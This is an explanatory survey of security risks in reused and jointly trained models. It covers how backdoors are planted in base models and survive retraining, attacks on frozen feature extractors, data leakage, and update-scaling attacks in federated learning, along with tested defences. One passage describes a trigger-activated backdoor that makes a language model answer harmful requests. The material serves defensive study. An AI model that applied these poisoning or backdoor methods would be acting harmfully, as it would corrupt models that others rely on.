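# Transfer learning in collaborative training: backdoors, data leaks and ownership disputes in reused models

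## How trained models pass from one party to another

In transfer learning, a developer takes a model that already performs one task, called the base model, and retrains it for another. The result is called the derived model. A large company can train a general image or language model on millions of examples, and a small firm with a few hundred examples and little computing power can then adapt that model at a fraction of the cost. The party that releases the base model is the supplier, and the party that retrains it is the reuser. Often the two have had no dealings with each other.

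Reusing a trained model is convenient, but it is also a security problem. The reuser receives a file of weights, millions or billions of numbers that somebody else set, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will do with every possible input. The supplier may have planted hidden behaviour in the weights. They may also hold traces of the supplier's training records, and the name on the file may misstate the model's origin.

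ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, treats transfer learning as part of collaborative AI. The term covers programs that train or run models together, programs that work alongside people, and people who exchange data, models and training capacity through an open marketplace. Human-machine teamwork has little bearing on reused models, but the other two categories cover nearly every way a model passes from one party to another.

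### One small network, retrained

Suppose a supplier has trained a five-layer network to sort photographs into 100 kinds of everyday object. The first four layers turn a photograph x into a list of 64 numbers, h(x). The earliest of them respond to edges and simple shapes, the later ones to more specific features. The fifth layer then works out a score for each class:

scores = W · h(x) + b

Here W is a 100 × 64 table of weights, and b holds one more number per class. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

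A plant nursery wants to distinguish three leaf diseases using 500 photographs. The option that takes the least computation is to keep the first four layers unchanged, as a feature extractor, and replace the fifth with a new layer trained on the three classes. That leaves 3 × 64 + 3 = 195 numbers to learn, few enough for 500 photographs. If the results are disappointing, the nursery can fine-tune the model in one of two ways. It can retrain the third and fourth layers as well, leaving only the earliest unchanged because edges look much the same in leaves as in teacups, or it can let training adjust every weight, starting from the supplier's values.

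ETSI lists the same options, but describes the last as transferring the model's structure and retraining all the weights, which leaves open where those weights start. The difference matters. A reuser who copies only the structure and starts from random weights throws away everything the supplier's model had learned, planted behaviour included. (Even a bare structure is not always safe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, describe "architectural" backdoors, which sit in the sequence of computations and not in the weights.)

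Adapters and model merging are newer methods. An adapter is a small set of added weights, such as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A developer trains it while the base model stays frozen, and can then share it as a separate file. Merging combines the weights of several models without any training, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. If a given weight is 0.50 in one model and 0.30 in the other, a 60/40 merge sets it to 0.42.

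The equation above also shows how a derived model can inherit problems from its base model. The nursery's new layer receives only h(x). If the supplier trained the first four layers so that h(x) is always the same list of numbers when a small sticker appears anywhere in the picture, the new layer will give the same diagnosis for every picture with the sticker. The sticker is a trigger, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a backdoor. ETSI notes that because transfer learning relies on the pre-trained model, it inherits the threats to that model, including backdoors and poisoned training data. A derived model can also become the base for another, so these threats can pass along a chain of reused models.

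Frozen layers are a weakness even when the supplier is honest. ETSI summarises an attack, published by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2018, that requires knowledge of only the public base model. The attacker alters a picture of a cat very slightly, until the last frozen layer gives the same output for it as for a picture of a dog. The later layers then process the cat picture just as they would the dog picture, whatever weights the reuser has trained.

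ETSI reports no measurements of its own on what reused models inherit. Its argument is weakest when the reuser retrains every layer, because training may overwrite what the supplier planted. Experiments are needed to determine how much survives.

### Federated learning, hubs and marketplaces

Federated learning suits parties that want a common model but cannot pool their data, such as hospitals with patient records. A central server coordinates the work. Slightly condensed from ETSI's account, one round runs as follows:

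1. The server selects the participants for the round and sends them the training settings.
2. It sends each of them the current shared model.
3. Each participant trains its copy on its own records, which never leave its premises.
4. Each returns an update, meaning the changes that this training made to the weights.
5. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. It may wait for all of them or go ahead with those that have arrived.
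6. The new model goes out to the participants and the next round begins.

The usual way to combine updates is an average in which participants with more records count for more. If w is the shared model's weights, Δₖ the update from participant k, nₖ the number of its records and n the total, then

new w = w + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

If three hospitals have the same number of records and their training would change a weight by +0.02, +0.04 and −0.03, the server raises that weight by 0.01, the average of the three changes.

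Transfer learning can enter this process at the start, when the first shared model is a base model from elsewhere. It also has a more specialised role in what *Federated and Transfer Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2022) calls federated transfer learning. There, organisations train jointly even though their records and recorded attributes barely overlap, so what one has learned needs adapting before another can use it.

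On a model hub, the supplier uploads a finished model, usually with a page of documentation called a model card, and anyone may download it. Suppliers and reusers do not train the model jointly. The largest hub is Hugging Face. A model marketplace works much the same way, except that the reuser pays. ETSI uses "marketplace" more loosely, for any platform on which people share models, data and experience, and does not mention payment. Payment changes the risks considerably. A buyer wants to test the model before paying, but the seller would rather not hand over the weights first. A seller can also profit directly by passing off someone else's model as original work.

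### How much reuse there is

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, and announces that NVIDIA has agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion.

Many of these models descend from others on the same site. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the network of links between them from the hub's records as of 3 February 2026. They found 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 14,455 merges and 124,908 quantized models, which are copies with less precise weights that take up less memory. A single connected family, which includes heavily reused base models such as BERT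 and GPT-2, accounts for 44% of the network.

A security database had flagged one sentiment classifier, but Nguyen and colleagues traced it through more than 655,000 downloads, 449 code repositories, 24 models fine-tuned from it and 82 public applications. The flaw was in a file format that can run code when a program loads the model, not in anything the network had learned, and only some of the fine-tuned models kept that format. A learned backdoor could have spread by the same routes.

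Commercial products also build on openly shared models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, have all used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies use these models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory because they are low-priced, easy to customise and perform well. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 from Kimi, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to news coverage on Slashdot. Smalley was reporting on a congressional investigation whose leaders want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. A company can download a model from any country once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as the investigation's report, by the House Homeland Security Committee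 (2026) and a second House committee, points out about Chinese models.

The share of models with no recorded origin is uncertain. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent and that 60% have no documentation at all. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites that paper for the claim that over 60% document no parentage, although the paper's 60% figure refers to documentation of any kind. An earlier analysis, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), also arrived at about 60%, but for models whose card was either missing or uninformative. Documentation may be more common than these figures suggest, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a card for 67% of models.

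*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the most direct count. It audited 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% had the tag that names a base model. Wei and colleagues could trace a parent for almost the same share. "More than 60%" is therefore a safe estimate of the share of models that name no parent, though about 70% is closer. Some of these models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. Hugging Face does not verify the tag, so some of the parents named by the other 30% may be false.

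### What each party can see and change

A reused model raises three questions: whether it behaves as its supplier claims, whose data someone could recover from it, and who made it. The supplier, the reuser and a fellow participant in joint training differ in how well they can answer each question or falsify the answer.

The supplier has the most power over a model's behaviour. It picks the training data and sets every weight before anyone else sees the model, though after release it usually sees neither the reuser's data nor the retraining. A reuser who has downloaded the weights can inspect, test and alter all of them, but can seldom examine the process that produced them. Few reusers seem to check either the weights or the process. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish models and people who build software with them, found that those who check a base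 model rely on its metadata and its supplier's reputation rather than on technical inspection. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found no provenance checks in the recurring code patterns they studied, but they looked only at projects that used flagged models, which more careful developers may have avoided.

A participant in federated learning sees its own records and each new version of the shared model. It can change only its own update, but that can be enough to corrupt the model. If the third hospital in the example sends −0.30 instead of −0.03, the server lowers the weight by 0.08 when it should have raised it by 0.01. The server cannot check the figure against the hospital's records, because the arrangement is meant to keep those records private. Hallaji and colleagues list both participants and the server as possible sources of a backdoor.

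Data can leak in several directions. The basic attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model predicts an illness, proof that it was trained on a patient's record may reveal that the patient is ill. Transfer learning exposes both the supplier's records and the reuser's. Hallaji and colleagues explain that an attacker with access to the base model can look for the supplier's records, while one with access only to the derived model can look for the reuser's records or, indirectly, the supplier's. If the reuser publishes the derived model or sells access to it, the supplier can also attack it, with the advantage of knowing exactly which weights the retraining started from. In federated learning, the server receives every individual update, while the other participants receive only the combined model, in a new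 version each round. A derived model may also retain traces of data the reuser knows nothing about, since it inherits them from the models it was built from and only 7.1% of the models in the *Permissive-Washing* audit had any declared datasets.

The reuser is best placed to misrepresent who made a model. Renaming a file, rewriting its model card and leaving the parent field blank take minutes, and further training or merging makes the resemblance to the original harder to see. The supplier can put an identifying mark in the weights before release, or later compare its weights with a suspect's if the suspect has published them. Federated models pose a different problem because many parties train them, and one that sent a harmful update can later deny it. ETSI recommends that joint projects keep records that rule out such denials.

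### Attack success rate

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Suppose an attacker wants a model to label every leaf photograph containing a certain sticker "healthy". A researcher adds the sticker to 1,000 photographs of diseased leaves. If the model labels 970 of them "healthy", the attack success rate is 97%. A model without the backdoor would also label a few of them "healthy" by mistake, so the rate is most informative when compared with that model's rate on the same photographs.

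Ordinary accuracy is measured separately, on different inputs. Suppose two models, one with a backdoor and one without, give identical answers to every photograph without the sticker. If they get 9,500 of 10,000 ordinary test photographs right, both score 95%. The scores would be the same whether the attack success rate was 97% or zero, because no test photograph contains the sticker. A competent attacker aims for this result, since nobody would use a model that did badly on ordinary inputs.

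A larger test set hardly helps. If the trigger is a sequence of three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would appear in random text at about one position in 125 trillion. The nursery cannot measure the attack success rate because it has only the weights and its 500 photographs and does not know the trigger.

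## A traffic-sign classifier whose backdoor survived retraining

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a US traffic-sign classifier, retrained the classifier on Swedish signs and measured how much of the backdoor remained. This was the first experiment to carry a backdoor through transfer learning, and much of the later work is aimed at overcoming the experiment's limits.

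In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker uploads a trained model to a public repository. A reuser downloads it, perhaps checks its accuracy on some test images, and adapts it to a task with different classes. The attacker plays no part in the adaptation. The attack succeeds if the derived model does well on the reuser's ordinary images but, when the trigger is present, gives different answers from a model derived from an honest base. Gu and colleagues did not change the network's architecture, so the backdoor could be stored only in the weights.

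### From US signs to Swedish signs

The US classifier sorted signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To plant the backdoor, the researchers added mislabeled copies of training images, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note over the bottom of the sign. In one version, they labeled every stop sign with a sticker "speed limit". The network misread more than 90% of such signs. It also misread a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it on it. In another version, the wrong labels were random. That network's accuracy was 86.4% on ordinary signs and 1.3% on signs with the sticker.

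In the random-label network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the sticker. Convolutional layers, the network's feature extractor, pick out local patterns in an image, and the fully connected layers after them turn those patterns into class scores. For the five-class Swedish task, Gu and colleagues kept every convolutional layer and trained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images.

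They then tried to strengthen the backdoor. Before releasing the US model, the attacker multiplies the input weights of the sticker neurons by a factor k, where k = 1 leaves them as they were. After retraining, the Swedish classifiers scored as follows:

| Base model | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
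| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the backdoored model did slightly better on ordinary signs than the honest one, so a reuser who compared the two would have picked the backdoored model. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Part of this drop occurred because the sticker hides some of the sign, which also lowered the honest model's accuracy by 2.5 points overall and 17.3 points on warning signs.

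The average drop of 25% reported in the paper's abstract is for k = 20, where accuracy on signs with the trigger was 25.1 points below the honest model's. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in accuracy on signs without the trigger, but their table shows a gap of 4.4 points from the honest model. At k = 100 that gap is 13 points, which a careful developer reusing the model might notice.

### Why retraining left the backdoor in place

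Take one sticker neuron, and suppose that it outputs 0 for every ordinary sign and 5 when the sticker is present. The first retrained layer multiplies this output by a weight w. During training, each image changes w by an amount proportional to

(error signal) × (output of the neuron)

The Swedish training images contain no stickers, so the second factor is always 0 and w keeps its random starting value. When a sticker appears, the neuron adds 5w to each unit in that layer. If w is 0.3 for one unit and −0.2 for another, the first goes up by 1.5 and the second goes down by 1.0. These changes sometimes alter the final answer, and setting k = 20 makes them roughly twenty times as large. Real sticker neurons probably respond slightly to ordinary signs too, which would explain why a large k also lowers accuracy on those signs.

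Gu and colleagues looked inside the Swedish network and found that the same three groups of neurons still fired for the sticker, which confirmed the first half of this account. The second half explains the main limit of the attack. Because the weights that receive the signal are random, the attacker can make the Swedish classifier worse but cannot choose its answers, so a supplier could not have used this method to make one particular Swedish sign pass for another.

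An attacker could easily have distributed such a model. The most popular repository at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, was a wiki page that listed 39 models, and an attacker could have edited it. For one well-liked model, the published checksum (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does) did not match the download, and nobody mentioned this in the model's 24 comments. Another 22 entries had no checksum. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which would stop a third party from swapping the file but would not protect against a dishonest supplier.

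### Choosing the new model's answer

A supplier who wants to control a model's output may want to target a class that doesn't exist yet. For example, a model that recognises celebrities has no output for an employee whom some company will add next year. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Regula Sub-rosa* by tying the trigger to features instead of a label. They called the result a latent backdoor.

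The attacker collects a few pictures of the future target and notes what the feature extractor outputs for them at some layer K. It then adjusts the weights up to that layer until any picture with the trigger gives nearly the same output:

h(any picture + trigger) ≈ h(picture of the target)

Finally, it restores the original last layer, so the target is no longer among the model's classes. The backdoor stays inactive until a reuser adds the target as a class. The reuser's own training, on clean data, then teaches the new layers to associate these features with the target, so they also classify inputs containing the trigger as that person. In *BadNets*, by contrast, the new layers had learned nothing about the sticker's signal.

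Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, using at most 50 pictures of the target in each. It succeeded 96.6% of the time for handwritten digits and 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. Accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as with a clean base model in three of the tasks, but for faces it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. In a more realistic test, a base model trained on German signs carried a backdoor aimed at the US stop sign, which the researchers photographed in the street with a smartphone. After retraining on US signs, the trigger worked every time. With a single photograph of the target, it worked 67.1% of the time. An attacker can also improve the odds by choosing several targets. With nine politicians as targets in one face model, the success rate was still 60%.

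The attack depends on the reuser keeping the right layers frozen. The attacker can encourage this in the model's documentation, where suppliers commonly recommend which layers to freeze, but a reuser may ignore the advice. When Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face model and then retrained any earlier layer as well, the attack's success rate fell to 0%.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, had already described an attack that survives retraining of every layer but has a narrower aim. The trigger is one particular input rather than a sticker. It could be the attacker's own photograph or a given patient's scan, and slightly blurred or noisy versions of it also work. The attacker alters a small share of the feature extractor's weights so that this input produces features like those of a reference picture from the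 desired class. The attacker doesn't need to know the reuser's data, which layers the reuser will add, or how the reuser will train them.

One test retrained all of a general image model to sort 3,239 photographs of skin lesions into three kinds. The derived model put the chosen photograph into the attacker's chosen category in 98% of trials. The attack succeeded in 96% of trials with spoken digits and 97% with faces, and accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point. In a steering system fed by three cameras, the squared error on the chosen scene was more than ten times the average for other scenes. More retraining did not stop the attack, whose success rate in the skin test levelled off at around 96% after 400 passes through the data. Changing the design of the added layers reduced the rate to no lower than 80%.

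These results seem to contradict the 0% that Yao and colleagues measured when they retrained earlier layers. The difference probably arises because a latent backdoor has to redirect every picture that contains the trigger, while Ji and colleagues had to redirect only one picture and its close neighbours. Clean training data will rarely include anything near that picture, so retraining is unlikely to move it back. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that a network with millions of weights can memorise a single exception without disturbing anything else. When they removed half of the filters from the face model, the attack worked less often, but ordinary accuracy also fell. However, the tests favoured the attacker in one way, because the chosen picture and the reference picture both came from the same collection as the reuser's data.

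### An attack that leaves the base model alone

An honest supplier does not remove the danger, since an attacker can work on the input instead of the model. This is the cat-and-dog attack from the previous section, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. Let T(x) be the output of the last frozen layer, layer K, for a picture x. To make the model take a source picture for a target picture, the attacker searches for an altered version of the source that

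- makes T(altered source) as close as possible to T(target), and
- differs from the source by less than a fixed amount, small enough for people to miss.

A perfect match would fool the later layers whatever their weights, but the match is only approximate because the permitted change is so small.

Wang and colleagues tried the attack on four tasks. For each, they used the retraining method that produced the most accurate model, and they counted an attempt as successful only if the model output the target picture's class.

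| Task | Layers frozen | Accuracy | Accuracy if all layers are retrained | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 75.85% | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 81.72% | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 94.39% | 43.7% |
| Flowers | none | 95.59% | 95.59% | 1.1% |

The more layers the reuser froze, the better the attack worked. The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker would accept any wrong answer instead of a specific one, with success rates of 100% for faces and irises, about 95% for traffic signs and 37% for flowers.

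The fourth column shows how retraining every layer, the remedy for latent backdoors, affects accuracy. Accuracy on flowers doesn't drop, because the base model had learned from everyday objects and needed thorough retraining anyway. Accuracy on faces falls by almost 23 points, because the reuser has too few pictures to train 16 layers. The remedy therefore does the most harm to accuracy for reusers with the least data.

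Retraining every layer also doesn't guarantee much protection if the weights barely change. Wang and colleagues followed the official tutorials for three machine-learning services and libraries and attacked the resulting models. When they retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on Google's model, 99.4% on Microsoft's and 88.0% on PyTorch's. When they retrained every layer in PyTorch, it still succeeded 87.4% of the time, probably because the tutorial used few passes and very small steps. *Renofeation* (2020) also found that an attack designed for last-layer retraining worked on models with every layer retrained. Models trained from random weights were much more robust, but often far less accurate.

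The attacker must know which base model the reuser started from, and can find out if only the last layer is new. In that case the derived model's scores are W · h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the reused layers. An image for which h(x) is all zeros leaves only b, whose entries are nearly equal. The attacker makes one such image for each public base model it suspects and sends them all to the derived model. The base model is the one whose image produces unusually even scores. In a test with seven base models, a standard measure of inequality among the scores stayed below 0.06 for the right model and above 0.44 for the wrong ones.

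Later attacks need equally little access. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* requires only the public base model. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used only the feature extractor to lower an image classifier's accuracy by more than 40%.

Wang and colleagues proposed three defences. The least demanding is to blank out random pixels before classifying a picture, which disrupts the attacker's finely tuned changes. In face recognition, it cut the attack's success rate from 92.6% to about 30%, but accuracy fell from 98.55% to 91.4%. It was useless for iris recognition, where blanking out just 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 52%. An attacker who knows about the defence can also prepare pictures that withstand it.

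The second defence retrains the whole derived model with an added requirement that its outputs at layer K differ from the base model's by at least a set amount. For faces, this cut the attack's success rate to 31% and lowered accuracy only to 95.69%. For irises, accuracy rose to 91%. Training took two hours instead of a few minutes, a modest increase for something done only once. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer still succeeded more than 90% of the time in both tasks. The researchers did not test the third idea, a majority vote among models derived from different base models, and they pointed to other work in which a single picture had fooled a whole group of models.

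### How long different backdoors last

Attackers also insert backdoors in different ways. The *BadNets* attacker trains the network on mislabelled pictures. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin edited the weights of a trained network directly in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), with success rates above 96% on four datasets. An architectural backdoor is a change to the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares all three methods.

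The architectural backdoor adds a connection from the original image straight to a late layer. A fixed calculation on this connection gives practically zero for ordinary images and a very large number for images containing a small black-and-white checkerboard. That number outweighs everything the network has computed. The calculation has no trainable weights, so training cannot change it.

For the comparison, a supplier trained a network on almost 20,000 images of German traffic signs and a reuser fine-tuned it on about 3,000 Belgian ones. Fine-tuning removed the hand-edited backdoor after one pass through the Belgian images, slowly weakened the trained one, and had no effect on the architectural one. The architectural backdoor also survived when the reuser threw away all the weights and trained the same design from scratch on photographs of celebrities. With the checkerboard present, accuracy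 fell to random guessing, and in one set of examples the network labelled every face as Will Smith.

The slow fading of the trained backdoor is consistent with *BadNets*, where the layers with the sticker neurons stayed frozen. The result for hand-edited weights fits less well with Hong and colleagues' claim that their method evades many defences meant to remove backdoors. However, withstanding such a defence and surviving retraining for a new task are different tests, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own on one small network. Their result does not show that hand-edited backdoors never last.

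Durability again limits the attacker's control. The architectural backdoor acts on all classes alike, so the attacker cannot choose the classifier's answer without a more irregular design. The backdoor also needs an unbroken path from input to output that bypasses the trainable layers. A reuser can look for such a path in the network's code, but finding it is much harder in a network designed by a search program than in a simple one. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that removing individual connections can disable simple versions with a single path, but not versions spread over several parts of the network.

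### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

Many reusers now start from a vision encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2, a general-purpose network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other tasks to build on. Attackers now target these encoders too. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks had one of two weaknesses. Some left a backdoor already active in the released encoder, where a reuser might find it. Others hid the backdoor well but relied on the reuser freezing layers or choosing a new task much like the old one.

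Their own backdoor is dormant on release and activates when the reuser fine-tunes the whole encoder on clean data. The attacker has to guess what kind of task the reuser will train it for and collect some similar images, but does not need the reuser's own. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder as stand-ins for the reuser's future model, and designs a faint pattern that works on all of them but not on the original. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together. Last, the attacker trains the encoder to stop responding to the pattern, without undoing the earlier training.

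In the main test, the encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, and the reuser's task was to sort aerial images into 45 kinds of scene. The attacker wanted every image with the pattern classified as a parking lot. The attack's success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, and the derived model classified 93% of ordinary images correctly. In the same test, a latent backdoor had a success rate of 2%, and the best of the other earlier methods had a rate of 22%.

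Learning the expected task in advance seems to protect the backdoor. The better the encoder already did on that task, the more of the backdoor remained after fine-tuning, presumably because the reuser's training then made smaller changes to the features that the task and the backdoor shared. But this is not enough by itself, since one earlier method also learned much of the task in advance and still reached only 12%. When Jin and colleagues replaced their pattern with a simpler one, fine-tuning also erased most of the effect.

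The attack also worked when the reuser's aerial images came from a different collection, with a success rate of 94% for ResNet-50, 61% for CLIP and 56% for DINOv2. On slides of lymph-node tissue, where the attacker's chosen answer was "no tumor", ResNet-50's success rate was 92%. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a model with only two possible answers would often output "no tumor" without any trigger. The rate was 72% among tumor slides that the model classified correctly without the trigger. In a single run with a LoRA adapter in place of full fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked 55% of the time.

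The attack can fail if the attacker guesses wrong about the reuser's data. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the reuser fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the pattern changed 0.04% of the answers, although both datasets had the same ten classes.

A reuser who tested the downloaded encoder would have found almost nothing, because the backdoor was not yet active. Removing it later was also difficult. Of the seven defences that Jin and colleagues tried, only one, made specifically for CLIP, both found and repaired the damage. Pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, cut the attack's success rate in the fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 87% to 20% but also lowered ordinary accuracy to 62%. When the researchers fine-tuned the pruned model again to recover that accuracy, the success rate rose to 48%.

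## Federated transfer learning: a backdoor planted by one participant

The suppliers in the previous section could set every weight in a base model, but a participant in joint training can change only its own update. In federated transfer learning, it also can't change most of the model. In *Let's Focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) acted as an ordinary participant and still made a shared model misclassify pictures they chose. They named the attack FB-FTL, short for a focused backdoor against federated transfer learning.

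In their set-up, the server first trains a whole classifier on public data, then freezes the feature extractor and sends the model to the participants, who retrain only the last few layers, each on its own private records. In the notation used earlier, h(x) stays fixed and the participants jointly train the layers after it. Like every participant, the attacker has the model, the public data and full control of its own training set. It cannot alter the feature extractor, see anyone else's records or choose how the server combines the updates. This set-up is simpler than the one Hallaji and colleagues describe, in which the participants' recorded attributes barely overlap, because here all the participants sort the same kind of picture into the same classes.

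### Why a sticker hardly works

Unlike the network in *BadNets*, an honest server's feature extractor has no neurons that respond to a sticker. Suppose a participant puts a sticker on its dog pictures and labels them "cat". The extractor's frozen layers produce almost the same output for a dog with a sticker as for a dog without one, so the last layers receive nearly identical numbers with two different labels. They cannot learn to react to the sticker, and may get worse at recognising dogs.

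This is roughly what happened in the journal version of the study, *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026). Four kinds of fixed patch had success rates below 5% on every image dataset tried. On CIFAR10, they also lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.8% to between 75% and 78%. When the attacker optimised the patch's pattern, the success rate rose to between 10% and 31%.

FB-FTL uses features that the extractor has already learned. The attacker uses a standard explanation tool to find the part of a picture that most influences the model's output, then covers it with a pattern computed so that the frozen layers produce features like those of the target class. The trigger therefore differs from picture to picture. Its position and pattern both matter. A computed pattern in a fixed corner succeeded 8% to 32% of the time, and also blotting out the picture's subject raised this to 23% to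 40%. The complete attack succeeded 72% to 91% of the time.

The journal version tested nine datasets, with one malicious participant out of ten:

| Dataset | Content | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | animals and vehicles | 81.3% | 91.1% |
| CINIC10 | the same classes, more pictures | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | house numbers | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 94.7% | 68.5% |
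| CARER | emotions in short texts | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| PathMNIST | bowel tissue slides | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| OCTMNIST | retinal scans | 72.4% | 96.7% |
| TissueMNIST | kidney cells | 67.2% | 77.1% |

The average success rate is 81%. The 2024 version also reports an average of about 80%, but for the four image datasets at the top of the table and with three malicious participants out of ten. The journal version's main runs had only one attacker, but they combined updates with FoolsGold, a defence that ended up helping the attack. FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that fake accounts run by one attacker will send similar updates. The honest participants' updates were similar too, so FoolsGold reduced their influence and left the attacker's at the maximum.

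A more serious gap is that the main results give no success rate for a model without the backdoor. The trigger hides a picture's subject beneath features of another class, so it might also fool a model that nobody has tampered with, as Wang and colleagues' altered cat picture did. Two of the study's results suggest this. A single attacker among 100 participants did at most five points worse than one among ten, although its update counted for a tenth as much. And when the attacker left halfway through training, the success rate fell by only about 5%. Arazzi and colleagues take the second result as evidence of a durable backdoor. But if the altered picture itself causes most of the errors, expelling the malicious participant would solve very little.

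The set-up also made the attacker's job easier. The public and private data were two halves of the same dataset, so the attacker could study examples very similar to the other participants'. The researchers acknowledge that public data in a real project may differ much more from the participants' records.

### How one update can replace the model

FB-FTL poisons training data. A cruder attack works on the update itself. If ten participants have equal numbers of records and G is the current shared model, the server computes

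new model = G + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

Suppose participant 10 wants the result to be its own model, M. An honest-looking update of M − G would take the shared model only a tenth of the way. So it sends ten times as much, Δ₁₀ = 10 · (M − G), and the formula becomes

new model = M + (Δ₁ + … + Δ₉) / 10

*How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) introduced model replacement, an attack in which one participant scales up its update to offset the averaging. For example, with ten participants, an attacker who wants to move a weight from 0.50 to 0.80 sends +3.00, because averaging divides the update by ten. If the other nine each send −0.01, the new weight is 0.791. If they each send −0.10, it is 0.71. The attack therefore works best late in training, when honest updates have become small. In federated transfer learning, it can replace only the layers that participants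 train.

The obvious remedy is a cap on the size of each update. Size here means the length of the update as a vector, written ‖Δ‖: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If an update is longer than the cap c, the server shrinks it to length c and keeps its direction:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, c / ‖Δ‖)

One participant can then move the shared model by at most c/10 in a round. With c = 1, an attacker that needs to move the model a distance of 3 can still do so by sending an update of length 1 in the same direction for 30 rounds, provided the other participants' updates don't undo the change. They may not, because the other participants' data contain no triggers and so don't train the model to respond correctly to one. Two colluding participants need half as many rounds. A lower cap slows the attack, but it also slows honest training.

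A backdoor added in small steps can last longer than one inserted all at once. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied a different kind of joint training, in which each participant holds a few consecutive layers of a language model and passes its results to the next. The attacker held one of four such stages in a model with a billion parameters. The backdoored model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, compared with about 20% after the same training without an attack. Further safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had inserted it all at once at the start. When the attacker had added it in small steps during training, it still worked more than 60% of the time after the safety training. These figures do not carry over to federated learning, because the attacker here fully controls its layers and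 no averaging dilutes its changes.

### Robust averages and certificates

The server can instead combine updates in a way that gives extreme values less influence. If nine participants want to raise a weight by about 0.03 and the attacker sends +3.00, the mean is about 0.33 but the median is still about 0.03. A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values before averaging, and Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. All three rules assume that honest updates resemble each other and malicious ones stand out. But an honest hospital with unusual patients can also stand out, so the server may discard a contribution that no other participant could make.

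FB-FTL mostly got past these rules. Arazzi and colleagues tested Krum, a trimmed mean, FoolsGold and two more elaborate filters, FLAME and CrowdGuard. Most of them noticeably reduced the success rate only on traffic signs, where it could still exceed 50%. The sixth defence, KDk, works before the participants join. While training the base model, the server softens each label by giving part of its weight to similar classes, which blurs the features that the attacker needs to copy. On house numbers, a slightly stronger setting of KDk cut the success rate from 61% to 32% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Stronger settings also weakened the attack on the other datasets, with some loss of accuracy.

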